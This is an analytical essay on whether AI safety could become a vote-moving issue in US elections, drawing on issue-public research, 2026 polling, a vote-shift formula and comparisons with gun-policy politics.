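*Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, shows how specific such concerns can be. Their 2025 survey invited more than 6,000 Canadians to describe in their own words a city issue they cared deeply about, and 45% named one. From 1,300 answers, they identified 32 issue publics, including groups for housing, policing and snow removal. Respondents gave up nothing by naming an issue, so far fewer than 45% would probably change their vote over it. But the survey found groups that a pollster's list of broad subjects would have missed.

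*The Development of an Issue Public* proposes a two-stage theory of how people come to join these groups. First, people share a nonpolitical interest or identity that has a hidden connection to an issue. Then an event makes that connection matter to them. The paper tests this on Taylor Swift's fans. Gun owners fit the theory easily, since a new gun law affects something they already own and value. People worried about AI safety have no obvious equivalent, because a catastrophe would threaten everyone and no possession or hobby connects those who worry about it.

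### When a priority favors a party

Hare and Lupton (2024) argue in *Priority Voting* that a priority can pull a voter directly toward the party the public associates with the issue, without working through candidates' positions. A voter with slightly conservative views on most policies might still choose a Democrat if she most wants the government to work on health care.

In a 2016 survey, 785 people picked and ranked the four issues, out of 16, that mattered most to them in choosing a candidate. The rankings fell along a single line, with the environment and income inequality toward one end and terrorism and military strength toward the other. A person's place on that line predicted which of two issues they ranked higher with 83% accuracy. Always guessing the more popular answer produced about twice as many errors.

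About a quarter of respondents had priorities to the left of the average and policy views to the right of it, or the reverse. These people were weaker partisans, and their votes were harder to predict. Across the whole sample, priorities predicted party and candidate choice even after accounting for policy views, though policy views mattered more.

Hare and Lupton tested whether people were simply choosing a candidate and then adopting matching priorities, using a survey that followed the same people from 2011 to 2019. Priorities in 2011 predicted votes in 2016, which makes it less likely that people simply took their priorities from the candidate they chose in 2016. But both the priorities and the votes could still come from something older, such as the politics of someone's family. People's priorities also barely changed over those eight years, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes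 to make AI safety a new priority for many voters.

If Hare and Lupton are right, the effect of making AI a priority depends on which party the public associates with it. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a significant advantage on AI in September 2026, but about half of adults trusted neither party on it in October. If the Democratic advantage lasted, voters who began to rank AI first would shift toward Democrats even in a race where the Republican wanted stricter rules. This could change who wins without rewarding any candidate's position on AI safety.

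### Why importance ratings predict so little

One possible reason is that voters don't know where the candidates stand. Krosnick had found that people who cared about an issue saw larger differences between the candidates, but those perceptions could be wrong. Robison's *Does Issue Importance Predict Learning about Candidates?* used a survey that questioned the same Americans repeatedly during the 2008 campaign to test whether people who rated an issue important were better at placing Barack Obama to the left of John McCain on it. Importance predicted a correct answer in only 2 of 38 tests, both in November. People who came to see an issue as more important during the year didn't learn more about the candidates' positions either.

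This could become a problem for AI. Voters who care about it may not know which candidate is on which side, even though the front-runners for the 2028 presidential election already clearly disagree on it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Where the candidates stand on AI*. But ignorance can't explain the weak results in the conjoint experiment, because respondents saw the candidates' positions.

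Party loyalty might also hide the effect. If most people who care about an issue already support the party that agrees with them, caring about it won't change their votes. Voters can also change their opinions to match their party's. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, asked 978 people in 2018 how much they cared about 20 issues. After the midterms, they asked the same people for their positions. For each question, they randomly showed respondents a statement that President Trump took the liberal side, a statement that he took the conservative side, or nothing about him.

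Republicans moved toward Trump's position whether he took the liberal or the conservative side. When he took the liberal side, those who didn't care about the issue moved 0.32 on a scale from −1 (oppose) to 1 (support), and those who cared very much moved 0.22. When he took the conservative side, those who didn't care moved 0.06 and those who cared very much moved 0.18. The ranges of uncertainty around these figures overlap, so the exact differences are not reliable. Still, caring about an issue seems to make people somewhat less willing to follow a leader who goes against their party's usual position, and more willing to follow one who keeps to it. It isn't clear which effect would apply to AI safety, because it has no long-established liberal or conservative side.

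Party loyalty can't explain the conjoint result either. Leeper and Robison assigned party and positions separately, so a Republican candidate was as likely as a Democrat to favor higher taxes on the rich. Respondents had to choose between their party and their preferred position often enough for a strong priority to show in their choices.

Both kinds of evidence make sense if importance ratings are a poor measure of what drives people's choices. People often don't know why they prefer a candidate, and when a survey asks, they may name whatever has been in the news. Six months before Hanretty and colleagues ran their experiment, the same respondents had named the most important issue facing the country in their own words. After three attacks in Britain in four months, terrorism came second, with 13%. The death penalty wasn't among the common answers, but it had a large effect on their choices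 in the experiment.

Barber and Pope's respondents also tended to rate issues highly, giving the top answer in 48% of their ratings and the second-highest in another 30%. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Leeper and Robison found the same pattern after adjusting for how high each person rated issues in general. If AI rises in importance in polls after a month of alarming news, the rise may therefore reflect the news more than it predicts the next election.

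### Experiments with candidates' positions on AI

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to choose between candidates with randomly assigned positions on AI safety, though two come close.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They used a national sample and larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Each respondent heard that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting states' power to regulate AI, or speeding up permits for data center power generation. Respondents then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

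Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, among both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates among voters aligned with either party in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but it did not hurt Republican candidates in other states. Democratic voters strongly opposed candidates who wanted faster power permits, while Republican voters had mixed reactions.

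Chance decided which candidate and position each person heard about, so the comparisons between positions are sound. The answers are weaker evidence of how people would vote. A Harris voter who is "more likely" to vote for a Democrat who favors liability was probably going to vote for the Democrat anyway. Respondents also had no opponent or other issues to weigh. Toscano and Stone advise caution about reports of vote shifting. Asking people directly whether something would change their vote has the same problem as asking what is important to them, according to Good Authority's *What voters say is important doesn’t actually affect their vote* (2024).

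The institute had also campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws before the survey. More importantly, none of the three positions concerned catastrophic risk. Other questions in the survey did, and 69% of respondents wanted large fines for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, while 70% wanted them if an AI gave instructions to a terrorist. But those were policy questions that didn't involve candidates.

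The other experiment had a proper conjoint design but did not include candidates. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed people in seven countries pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. People generally preferred proposals that protected safety, those written by governments, and those that applied internationally. The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

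Those results show what people want from AI policy when they don't have to weigh it against other issues. A voter who strongly prefers the safer proposal might still vote for a candidate who doesn't support it but promises lower prices.

### What a better experiment would need

A useful experiment would put AI safety in competition with the things that usually decide elections. Each pair of candidates should be a Democrat and a Republican with positions on the cost of living, health care and immigration as well as AI. The AI position should concern a policy on severe harm, such as required testing for dangerous capabilities, and data centers should be a separate item. Otherwise the result would be ambiguous in the same way as the exit polls.

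Researchers should measure how often people choose the other party's candidate when only that candidate shares their position on AI safety, and compare this with how often similar people cross over when the candidates agree about AI. They should also run a version in which both candidates belong to the respondent's party, as in a primary, because a priority too weak to overcome party loyalty might still matter there.

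The hardest requirement to meet is the sample size. If 2% of voters are in the group of interest and each person sees five pairs of candidates who disagree about AI safety, a sample of 1,000 would include 20 of these voters, who would make 100 choices. The margin of error on how often they picked the safety candidate would be about 10 points. Cutting it to 3 points would take about 1,070 choices from about 210 such voters, and so a sample of nearly 11,000. The sample would need to be somewhat larger than that, because five choices by one person provide less information than one choice by each of five people. If the group were only 1% of voters, the share that Mills reported for AI as a whole after the midterms, the sample would have to be twice as large.

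Researchers could invite everyone who had named AI as a top issue in earlier polls, along with a comparison group who hadn't, instead of surveying 11,000 people at random. They would probably need to invite extra people, since about a quarter of Leeper and Robison's respondents didn't come back for the second survey.

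## Calculating how many votes AI safety could move

Nobody will know what share of worried voters would change their vote until someone runs an experiment of that size. But a few numbers are enough to calculate how large that share would have to be to reverse a result.

### The formula

Take a race between two candidates, one of whom favors stricter AI safety rules. Four shares determine how many votes the issue takes from her opponent:

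- P is the share of all voters who give AI safety a high priority and want stricter rules.
- O is the share of those voters who would otherwise back her opponent.
- K is the share of that group who know that the candidates differ on AI safety, and which one is stricter.
- S is the share of those who know and then switch.

change in her margin = 2 × P × O × K × S

The 2 is there because each switcher adds a vote to her total and removes one from her opponent's. If she trails by 150 votes and 100 of her opponent's voters switch to her, she wins by 50.

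Some voters who care about AI want the opposite, perhaps because they work in the industry or think that rules would let China get ahead. Their votes come off her gain, and the same multiplication gives the number. Turnout needs a correction too. Someone who would have stayed home gives her a vote without taking one from her opponent, so that person counts once:

change in her margin = 2 × (product for voters moving toward her) − 2 × (product for voters moving away) + net turnout

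Net turnout is the candidate's gain from people who vote, or stay home, only because of AI safety, minus her opponent's gain, as a share of all voters. It also includes people who vote but skip the race. In New York's 21st congressional district, the unofficial tallies in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary* show 6,791 blank ballots and a winning margin of 5,129 votes.

As an example with illustrative numbers, suppose 6% of the 300,000 voters in a House race prioritize AI safety (18,000 people). Half of them would otherwise back the opponent (9,000), half of those know that the candidates differ (4,500), and a fifth of those switch (900). So 0.3% of all voters switch, and the margin changes by 0.6 points, or 1,800 votes.

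Only the 6% figure comes from a poll (Jain's), and it is an upper limit. If we instead use the 1% that Cygnal found after the midterms, 150 people switch and the margin changes by 0.1 points. If we use the 2% who ranked AI that highly and also thought extinction likely, the margin changes by 0.2 points.

The corrections can matter as much as the starting figure. Suppose that 6% prioritize AI and want stricter rules, another 2% prioritize it but want fewer rules, and the other shares are unchanged. The second group reduces the stricter candidate's gain by 0.2 points. If the issue also brings out 300 extra voters for her, that adds 0.1 points, for a net gain of 0.5.

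Each share applies only to the people left after the previous one. Even if half the electorate knows where the candidates stand, that share may be different among the opponent's supporters who care about AI.

### Which share matters most

The formula multiplies the four shares, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But some shares could plausibly be further from their example values than others. In this table, one share changes at a time and the others keep their example values. The low and high values are rough guesses.

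| Share | Low | Example | High | Change in margin, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, prioritize AI safety | 1% | 6% | 12% | 0.1 to 1.2 points |
| O, would back the opponent | 20% | 50% | 70% | 0.24 to 0.84 points |
| K, know the candidates differ | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.12 to 1.08 points |
| S, switch | 2% | 20% | 60% | 0.06 to 1.8 points |

The switching rate has the widest range and the least evidence behind it. Leeper and Robison's experiment gives reason to doubt that it is high, and so does the 2026 campaign. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported a July Pew Research Center survey in which 42% of registered voters thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against President Trump and 22% as a vote for him. A candidate's views on testing AI models would be unlikely to change many of those votes.

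In the same survey, 20% of registered voters were unsure or favored someone other than the two major-party candidates, which is a crude reason to set S at about 20%. But an undecided voter who ends up choosing the stricter candidate adds only one vote to the margin, because the opponent never had that vote to lose.

P and S also move in opposite directions. If P is the 35% who included AI among their most important issues in the October AP-NORC poll, and the other inputs stay the same, including an S of 20%, the change is 3.5 points, enough to decide dozens of races. But most of those people also included the economy and health care, and far fewer than 20% of them would switch over AI. If S is 2%, the change is 0.35 points. Large estimates of AI's effect on votes usually combine a broad definition of priority with a switching rate that only committed voters would reach.

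### How many 2026 races were that close

The Green Papers list five House races with margins between 1.7 and 2 points. Turnout in these races ranged from about 250,000 to 368,000 voters, so 0.6 points is 1,500 to 2,200 votes and 0.1 points is 250 to 370.

At least two House races in 2026 were closer than the larger figure. In Minnesota's 1st district, the Democrat Jake Johnson led Representative Brad Finstad by 324 votes before a recount (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), and Johnson won. In North Carolina's 5th, the Democrat Chuck Hubbard led Representative Virginia Foxx by just over 300 votes when she asked for a recount (Greene, 2026, *How Do Election Recounts Work*). Even with 1% in place of 6%, the formula gives about 300 votes in a district of 300,000, which is close to both leads. In North Carolina's 10th, the margin was over 2,500, probably too large for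 AI safety to have decided the race under either percentage.

The effect in the example was too small to reverse the races on the Green Papers list, which include Arkansas's 2nd district (decided by 4,423 votes), Michigan's 4th (6,504) and Texas's 2nd (5,581). Julia Letlow's margin in Louisiana's Senate race was 25,797 votes, or 1.76 points. Reversing any of these results would take about three times the effect in the example. If 60% of informed voters had switched instead of 20%, the 1.8-point change would have just covered the margins in Arkansas, Michigan and the Louisiana Senate race, but not Texas.

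AI safety also could not have flipped every close race, because the issue has to help the candidate who lost. In roughly half of close races, it would only have added to the winner's lead. Many candidates never mention the subject, which makes K close to zero. In 2024, six House races had margins under 1 point, according to Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*. If those margins were evenly spread, three or four races were within 0.6 points, and the issue could have helped the loser in about two. If the candidates visibly disagreed about AI safety in a quarter of races, the expected number of changed seats is less than one.

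Deciding control of Congress is harder, and how much harder depends on the year. Democrats had won 260 House seats by December 4, 2026, with two races undecided (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). They would have lost their majority only if 43 of those seats had gone the other way. Their Senate majority was 56 to 44 (Singham 2026, *Democrats will likely end up with 260 seats in the house*), so Republicans would have needed six more seats to keep control with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. No plausible estimate of AI safety's effect comes close to changing that many seats in either chamber.

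In 2024, a combined 7,309 votes in the three closest Republican wins decided control of the House. That averages about 2,400 votes per district, or 0.6 points if 400,000 people vote. An effect the size of the example might just have changed who ran the House, if the Democrat in all three districts had been recognizably stricter on AI.

State legislatures write AI laws too, and their districts are much smaller. Skinner reported that Representative Keresa Richardson led by seven votes in Texas's 61st House district before a recount, so four voters switching sides would have reversed that count. In Indiana's 45th Senate district, the margin before the recount was 297 votes, or 0.6 percentage points.

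### The same sum in a primary

In a primary, P can rise because members of an issue public turn out more, and S can rise because nobody has to leave their party. But K may fall, since candidates of the same party often agree and get little news coverage.

Suppose 60,000 people vote in a party's primary for a House seat. Turnout among voters who prioritize AI safety is one and a half times the average, so they make up 9% of the voters instead of 6%. O and K stay at 50%, and 40% of informed voters switch. Then 540 people (0.9%) switch, and the margin changes by 1,080 votes, or 1.8 points. In points, that is three times the effect in the general election from the same number of worried residents. In votes, the effect is smaller, and a few thousand votes can decide a primary only if the race is close.

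Some elections are close enough for a few thousand votes to decide them. In August 2026, David Crowley won Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor by half a point, or about 3,800 votes, according to *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026). If about 1,900 people had switched from Crowley to Francesca Hong, she would have been the nominee. In a race with more than two candidates, the number of votes needed depends on where they come from, because a vote that moves from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, while a vote that moves from a minor candidate to the runner-up narrows it by one.

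### Do voters know that the candidates differ?

K depends on two things that can fail separately. The candidates have to take different positions, and voters have to notice.

Voters have a hard time telling candidates apart on a popular policy. In late September, 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). A candidate whose opponent supports guardrails can easily respond by supporting them too. One might then vote for mandatory testing and the other for a voluntary code, but voters can't tell that from their speeches.

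Voters may also miss a difference that is plain to people who follow politics. In September 2026, Trump was attacking people who warned of disaster from AI, and Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called his approach "all-gas, no-brakes." *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters taken that week, found that 55% thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, 13% thought the reverse and 32% weren't sure.

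Some of the 55% were guessing. If guesses split evenly, the 13% who gave the other answer were matched by another 13% who guessed right, which leaves about 42% who knew. Among Republicans, 42% chose innovation and 28% chose safety, so by the same reasoning only about 14% knew. This correction is rough, because some Republicans may have looked at Trump's record and sincerely concluded that he favored safety. But 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves, and many probably assumed that the president agreed with them. Krosnick had to correct for the same tendency in his own study.

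This lowers the formula's estimate, because a Democrat running on AI safety needs to win over people who would otherwise vote Republican. If only 14% of them know that the candidates differ, the example's 0.6 points falls to 0.17. The share who know could be even lower in a House race, since House candidates get far less coverage than Trump.

Advertising can raise K quickly in a single race, as groups on both sides of the AI debate tried to do in a New York congressional primary in 2026. Across hundreds of races, voters usually rely on the party label, which takes less effort.

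### Which party voters trust on AI

A party owns an issue when voters see it as the best party to handle that issue, so voters who care about it don't need to study the candidates. The political scientist John Petrocik argued in the 1990s that parties earn this reputation through years of attention to a problem and ties to the groups it affects, and that campaigns mostly try to make voters think about the issues their party already owns.

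A party that owns an issue has a lasting lead on it. Democrats have led on health care in every reading published by NBC News (2026) since 1991, by between 6 and 48 points, and Republicans have led on crime in every reading since 1993 except one. A party can still damage its reputation on an issue it owns. The Democratic lead on health care shrank from 36 points in January 2008 to 6 in December 2013, after the disastrous launch of the Affordable Care Act's insurance website. On some issues, the lead switches from one party to the other. Democrats led on immigration by 6 points in October 2020, and Republicans led by 9 a year later.

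Neither party had a clear lead on AI in early 2026. In NBC's survey from February 27 to March 3, 20% of voters thought Republicans would do a better job on AI and 19% thought Democrats would, while 33% thought neither would do a good job and 24% thought they were about the same. Both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue in the poll, according to Smith (2026), in *Poll*. Bill McInturff, a Republican and one of the pollsters, called the issue "up for grabs."

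Later polls appear to contradict each other. Fox News (2026) found Democrats ahead by 5 points in April. A New York Times/Siena poll that Rothschild reported on September 15 had Republicans ahead 42% to 40%, their only lead on any issue in the poll. Within a week, Rasmussen Reports found a "significant advantage" for Democrats, and by the end of the month Quinnipiac found them ahead by 13 points. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a 9-point Democratic lead in early October. *Party Handling of Issues*, a poll from late 2025, had results similar to NBC's.

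| Poll | When | Democrats | Republicans | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Party Handling of Issues* | Late 2025 | 18% | 20% | 30% about the same, 33% not sure |
| NBC News | February 27–March 3 | 19% | 20% | 24% same, 33% neither, 4% not sure |
| Fox News | April 17–20 | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Pew, in Daniller and colleagues | July 6–12 | 22% | 23% | 51% agree with neither |
| New York Times/Siena, in Rothschild | Published September 15 | 40% | 42% | 18% |
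| Quinnipiac University | Published September 29 | 42% | 29% | 13% volunteered "no difference," 16% no opinion |
| Navigator Research | October 1–5 | 32% | 23% | 44% neither or unsure |

Much of the disagreement between polls comes from which answers they offered. When pollsters let people say that neither party was better, or that the two were about the same, between 38% and 55% chose a party. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it, and 71% chose a party. In Fox's poll almost everyone chose one, and 84% of Republicans chose their own. People who have no view on AI but have to pick a party will mostly pick their own, so such a poll mainly measures how popular the parties are.

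The parties' overall popularity also explains part of the Democratic lead. Quinnipiac found that Democrats led by 13 points on AI, but voters in the same poll preferred a Democratic House by 12 points. Democrats led by 24 points on health care, an established strength of theirs. Navigator asked about "Trump and Republicans" instead of Republicans alone, and 52% of its respondents disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so its wording may have reduced Republican support.

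Yet some of the shift was probably real. The polls that found Democrats clearly ahead all came after mid-September, when warnings about AI were filling the news and Trump was mocking them. They include one from Rasmussen, whose polls have often been more favorable to Republicans than other firms' have. The New York Times/Siena result is within that poll's margin of error, so it is consistent with a tie just before opinion moved. Even after the shift, 44% of Navigator's respondents trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration.

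For the formula, the party label was therefore a weak substitute for knowing the candidates in 2026. These polls also asked about AI in general, so even if one party had a clear lead, a voter worried about catastrophe couldn't tell from it which candidates would vote for a testing law.

### How parties come to take opposite sides

The best-known account of how a party label acquires a new meaning is *Issue Evolution* (1989), by the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson. Their case was race. In the 1950s, Republicans in Congress were, if anything, slightly more liberal on civil rights than Democrats, whose party included the segregationist South. The change then came in steps:

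1. Politicians moved first. The 1958 elections brought more northern liberals into the Senate as Democrats, and in 1964 the Republican presidential candidate, Barry Goldwater, opposed the Civil Rights Act that the Democratic president, Lyndon Johnson, signed.
2. Party activists followed, as people who disagreed with their party's new direction dropped out and others joined.
3. The public began to see a clear difference between the parties.
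4. Ordinary voters' party loyalties slowly lined up with their views on race, partly because younger voters replaced older ones.

Most issues never get past the first step. Carmines and Stimson thought that politicians on the losing side have the strongest reason to try new ones, because they gain from issues that split the majority. They had also argued in 1980 that voters can act on "easy" issues, which concern goals and provoke a gut response, without knowing much about politics. "Hard" issues concern the means and take some study. AI safety includes both kinds. Whether to let companies build something that could kill everyone is an easy issue, and whether a federal agency should license models above a certain computing threshold is a very hard one.

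In autumn 2026, AI was still at the first step. Trump had taken a side, but other Republicans' views were more nuanced, and Rothschild described Democrats as "all over the map" on what to do. The 2028 candidates could quickly move AI past that step. Once voters can see a difference between the parties, some will follow their own, as Barber and Pope's respondents did. A Republican who puts safety first today but doesn't care much about it might drop that view if it became a Democratic position.

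### What division gains and what it costs

A clear split between the parties raises K, but over time it lowers O, because people who care about the issue end up in the party that agrees with them. Here is the same illustrative calculation at three points in that process, with P at 6% and S at 20% throughout:

| Stage | O | K | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties blurred | 50% | 20% | 0.24 points |
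| Parties newly divided | 40% | 70% | 0.67 points |
| Voters sorted | 10% | 90% | 0.22 points |

AI safety would move the most votes in the middle stage, when voters can tell the parties apart on the issue but haven't yet switched. After that, few people are left to win over. The election would have gone differently without the voters who switched, but neither party has much reason to compete for them, because their new party can take them for granted and the other has given up on them.

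Division between the parties also reduces support in Congress. With 56 senators, Democrats would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, and division could weaken that agreement. But broad agreement among voters hadn't led candidates to compete visibly on the issue, and a politician can ignore a popular view with little risk if no opponent will use it against him.

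A split between the parties over AI safety would do more to change who wins elections, but keeping the support of voters in both parties probably matters more for passing a law on dangerous models in the next few years, under a Republican president. Primaries partly avoid this tradeoff, since candidates within each party can disagree about AI safety without the parties taking opposite sides. This requires organizing in both parties.

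### When small parties can win seats

The calculation so far assumes that each seat goes to one winner. It changes under proportional representation, where parties get seats roughly in proportion to their votes. A small party gains the same amount whichever rival loses the voter, so O and the factor of 2 drop out. A party founded for a cause barely has to explain its position, so K can approach 100%. The result depends instead on whether the party wins the minimum share of votes needed to enter parliament.

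The German Greens are the standard example. In the 1980 West German election, they won 1.5% of the vote and no seats, because the law required 5%. In March 1983 they won 5.6%, which gave them 27 of the 498 voting seats in the Bundestag, the national parliament, though they won no districts. Under American rules, the same votes would have won them no seats. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats had a majority without the Greens, so the Greens didn't decide who governed. But they now had seats, public money and a platform, and the Social Democrats had to compete with them for environmentalists' votes. In 1998 the Greens joined a national government.

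Even under proportional representation, a party devoted to AI safety would win few or no seats if few people ranked the issue highly. If 6% of voters prioritized AI safety, all of them knew about the party and 20% voted for it, it would get 1.2% of the vote. That would win no seats in Germany, where the party would need 5%, or five-sixths of those voters. It would probably win one seat in the Netherlands, where a party needs only about 0.67%. The Greens drew on several causes, including opposition to nuclear power and to new missiles, which a party for AI safety alone could not do.

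In the United States, a small party is more likely to take votes from the major candidate closest to its views. In Colorado's 3rd district in 2026, a Libertarian and an unaffiliated candidate together won 10,895 votes, more than the Republican's 6,308-vote margin over the Democrat. An AI safety candidate who took a few thousand votes in such a race could cause the major candidate who is stricter on AI to lose.

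This effect is weaker in states that require a majority to win. No candidate won a majority in Louisiana's 5th and 6th House districts in November, so each went to a runoff on December 12, and supporters of the eliminated candidates could choose again. A small party with 2% of the vote can bargain with the remaining candidates in the weeks between the rounds, if its voters would follow its advice.

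## Gun policy and immigration: when a smaller group cares more

For decades, Americans who vote based on gun rights have helped to stop laws that most of the public wants, without needing a party of their own. This is one of the best-documented cases of a minority beating a majority in American politics.

Roughly nine in ten Americans favor criminal background checks for every gun buyer, including in private sales and at gun shows, according to Stanford Public Pulse's review of national surveys. *Gun Policy*, the October 2026 version of that review by Newport, Neman and Fufunan, found no survey question on which more than 15% of adults wanted gun laws to be less strict.

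Federal law requires a background check only when the seller is a licensed dealer. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the Senate voted on an amendment that would have extended checks to gun shows and online sales. It got 54 votes and needed 60. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 was the first significant federal gun law in nearly 30 years, according to Goss and Lacombe's *Why Do Issues “Whose Time Has Come” Stick Around?*. The act added a search of juvenile records for buyers under 21 and gave states money for programs that keep guns from dangerous people, but it did not require checks for most private sales.

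Starting in the mid-to-late 2000s, legislatures in 23 states stopped requiring a permit to carry a concealed gun, although 75% to 80% of Americans oppose carrying one without a permit.

Support for gun laws is weaker than some of these figures suggest. In 2016, Maine voters narrowly rejected a ballot measure to require background checks on private gun sales, and Nevada voters approved one by less than a percentage point. But that doesn't explain why states loosened rules that three-quarters of the public wanted to keep.

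### Feeling strongly and acting on it

In 1978 and 2011, the sociologist Howard Schuman tested whether opponents of gun laws feel more strongly than supporters do, and found that this was only partly right. Majorities in both surveys favored a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. In 2011 the split was 57% to 43%, according to Schuman's account in *The Gun Control Paradox*, published in Contexts.

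The surveys then measured the strength of those opinions in three ways, with different results:

- **Feeling.** People said how strong their feelings about gun permits were compared with their feelings on other public issues. Supporters felt as strongly as opponents in 1978 and more strongly in 2011, according to Washington Monthly.
- **Voting.** People said how important a candidate's position on permits was when they voted for Congress. Opponents were slightly more likely to call it very important or one of the most important issues.
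- **Action.** People said whether they had ever written to a public official about gun permits or given money to an organization concerned with them. In 2011, 13% of opponents had done both, compared with 3% of supporters.

About 5.6% of everyone in the 2011 survey therefore opposed permits and had both written and given money, while about 1.7% supported permits and had done both. Among these most active people, a legislator would have heard from about three opponents for every supporter, even though the public favored permits by 14 points.

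The question about action is probably the best of the three because it asks about something people have already done that took some effort. The voting question is hypothetical, and importance ratings predict votes poorly. The action question still relies on people's memories, but the Pew Research Center repeated the follow-up questions in January 2013 and found the same pattern.

Organization seems to matter as well as conviction. Among opponents who had both written and given money, 34% belonged to the National Rifle Association (NRA), compared with 4% of other opponents. The survey can't show whether the NRA made its members active or attracted people who were already active.

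A study from 2025, *Alignment between self- and perceived peer support for specific firearm policies*, tested another explanation: conservatives who support gun laws may keep quiet because they fear that their community would turn against them. Researchers at Rutgers University surveyed 7,529 adults in nine states in mid-2023 about nine policies. Four of them had the broadest support, according to Rutgers Health's *Conservatives Privately Support Several Firearm Policies, but Don’t Publicly Demand Them*:

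| Policy | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal background checks | 86.0% | 87.2% | 96.1% |
| Licensing | 70.1% | 77.4% | 94.3% |
| Extreme risk protection orders | 64.5% | 75.3% | 90.8% |
| Secure storage laws | 49.7% | 66.8% | 84.6% |

Conservatives who supported a policy were just as likely as other supporters to think their peers agreed with them, so fear of disapproval probably isn't what keeps them quiet. Michael Anestis, who led the study, suggested that these laws might be a lower priority for conservatives than for liberals. That is plausible, but the study didn't measure priority.

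Polls that do ask about priority fit his suggestion. In WUSF's *Why doesn't gun violence move voters like other issues?*, the pollster Ashley Koning said that gun control usually isn't one of the issues Americans call most important to their vote, except among younger people.

### Why a senator might side with the minority

Bouton and colleagues built a model of how a small group of committed voters can outweigh a large majority. It follows one politician through a term with two halves:

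1. In each half she votes on one bill about the issue. She has her own view, and voting against it costs her something.
2. Most voters ignore the issue when they choose a candidate. Two minorities, one on each side, care about it a great deal. The strength of each minority is its size multiplied by how much its members care.
3. Only some voters know how she voted, and more of them know about a recent vote than an old one.
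4. Voters then decide whether to re-elect her. Siding with the stronger minority raises her chance of winning.
5. She votes against her own view if the gain in her chance of winning is worth more to her than the cost.

The gain from one vote is:

gain = (effect of voters' approval on her chance of winning) × (share of voters who know about the vote) × (strength of one minority − strength of the other)

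Suppose that 5% of voters are committed to gun rights and care 4 units each, for a strength of 0.20, while 2% are committed to gun control and care 2 units each, for a strength of 0.04. The gap is 0.16. Suppose also that the formula's first term is 0.5, and that 20% of voters know about a vote the politician casts early in her time in office, but 60% know about one she casts late. Siding with gun owners then gains her 1.6 percentage points early and 4.8 points late. If she needs a gain of at least 3 points to vote against her own view, she will do it only late in her time in office. The table shows what she does if the gap is half or twice as large. All of these numbers are illustrative.

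| Gap in strength | Gain from an early vote | Gain from a late vote | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | Follows her own view both times |
| 0.16 | 1.6 points | 4.8 points | Follows her own view early and the minority's late |
| 0.32 | 3.2 points | 9.6 points | Follows the minority both times |

The formula doesn't include the majority's opinion, so even if nine in ten voters favor a bill, they add nothing to either side unless some of them will choose a candidate based on it.

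Researchers can test the model's predictions on Senate votes because a third of senators face re-election every two years, so on any bill some are close to an election and others are not. Bouton and colleagues used 15 gun votes (1994 to 2012) from a list kept by the lobbying group Gun Owners of America, and 397 environmental votes (1971 to 2012) from the League of Conservation Voters.

Democratic senators in the last two years of their terms were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote pro-gun than Democrats with longer to go. When the researchers compared each senator with his or her own earlier votes, they found a shift of about 10 points. Tom Harkin of Iowa, for example, voted pro-gun only once, in 2008, on the only gun vote that fell in the last two years of one of his terms. Republicans, who mostly agreed with gun owners already, didn't change. Senators of both parties also didn't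 change their votes on abortion, where both sides have committed minorities.

The shift also did not appear among Democrats who were retiring or held safe seats, as the model predicts. This is weak support because only 14 senators in the gun data were retiring at some point and only 14 held safe seats, so a real shift could easily go unnoticed. A better test used subscriptions to gun magazines in each state. Democrats shifted only where subscriptions were neither very low nor very high, which matches the middle row of the table.

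The measured effect is too small to explain the defeat of background checks. In a Senate with 48 Democrats, about 16 would be in the last two years of their terms, so a shift of 7 to 10 points amounts to between one and two votes. The 2013 amendment fell six votes short. But the calculation misses senators who side with gun owners throughout their terms and so never shift. The total influence of gun owners must therefore be larger than the shift, but it can't be measured from these votes.

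The environmental results are more relevant to AI safety, because the committed minority on that issue wants new rules. Republican senators were 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points more likely to vote for environmental protection as re-election approached. The effect is much smaller than on guns, but it shows that a small group can push politicians toward regulation as well as away from it.

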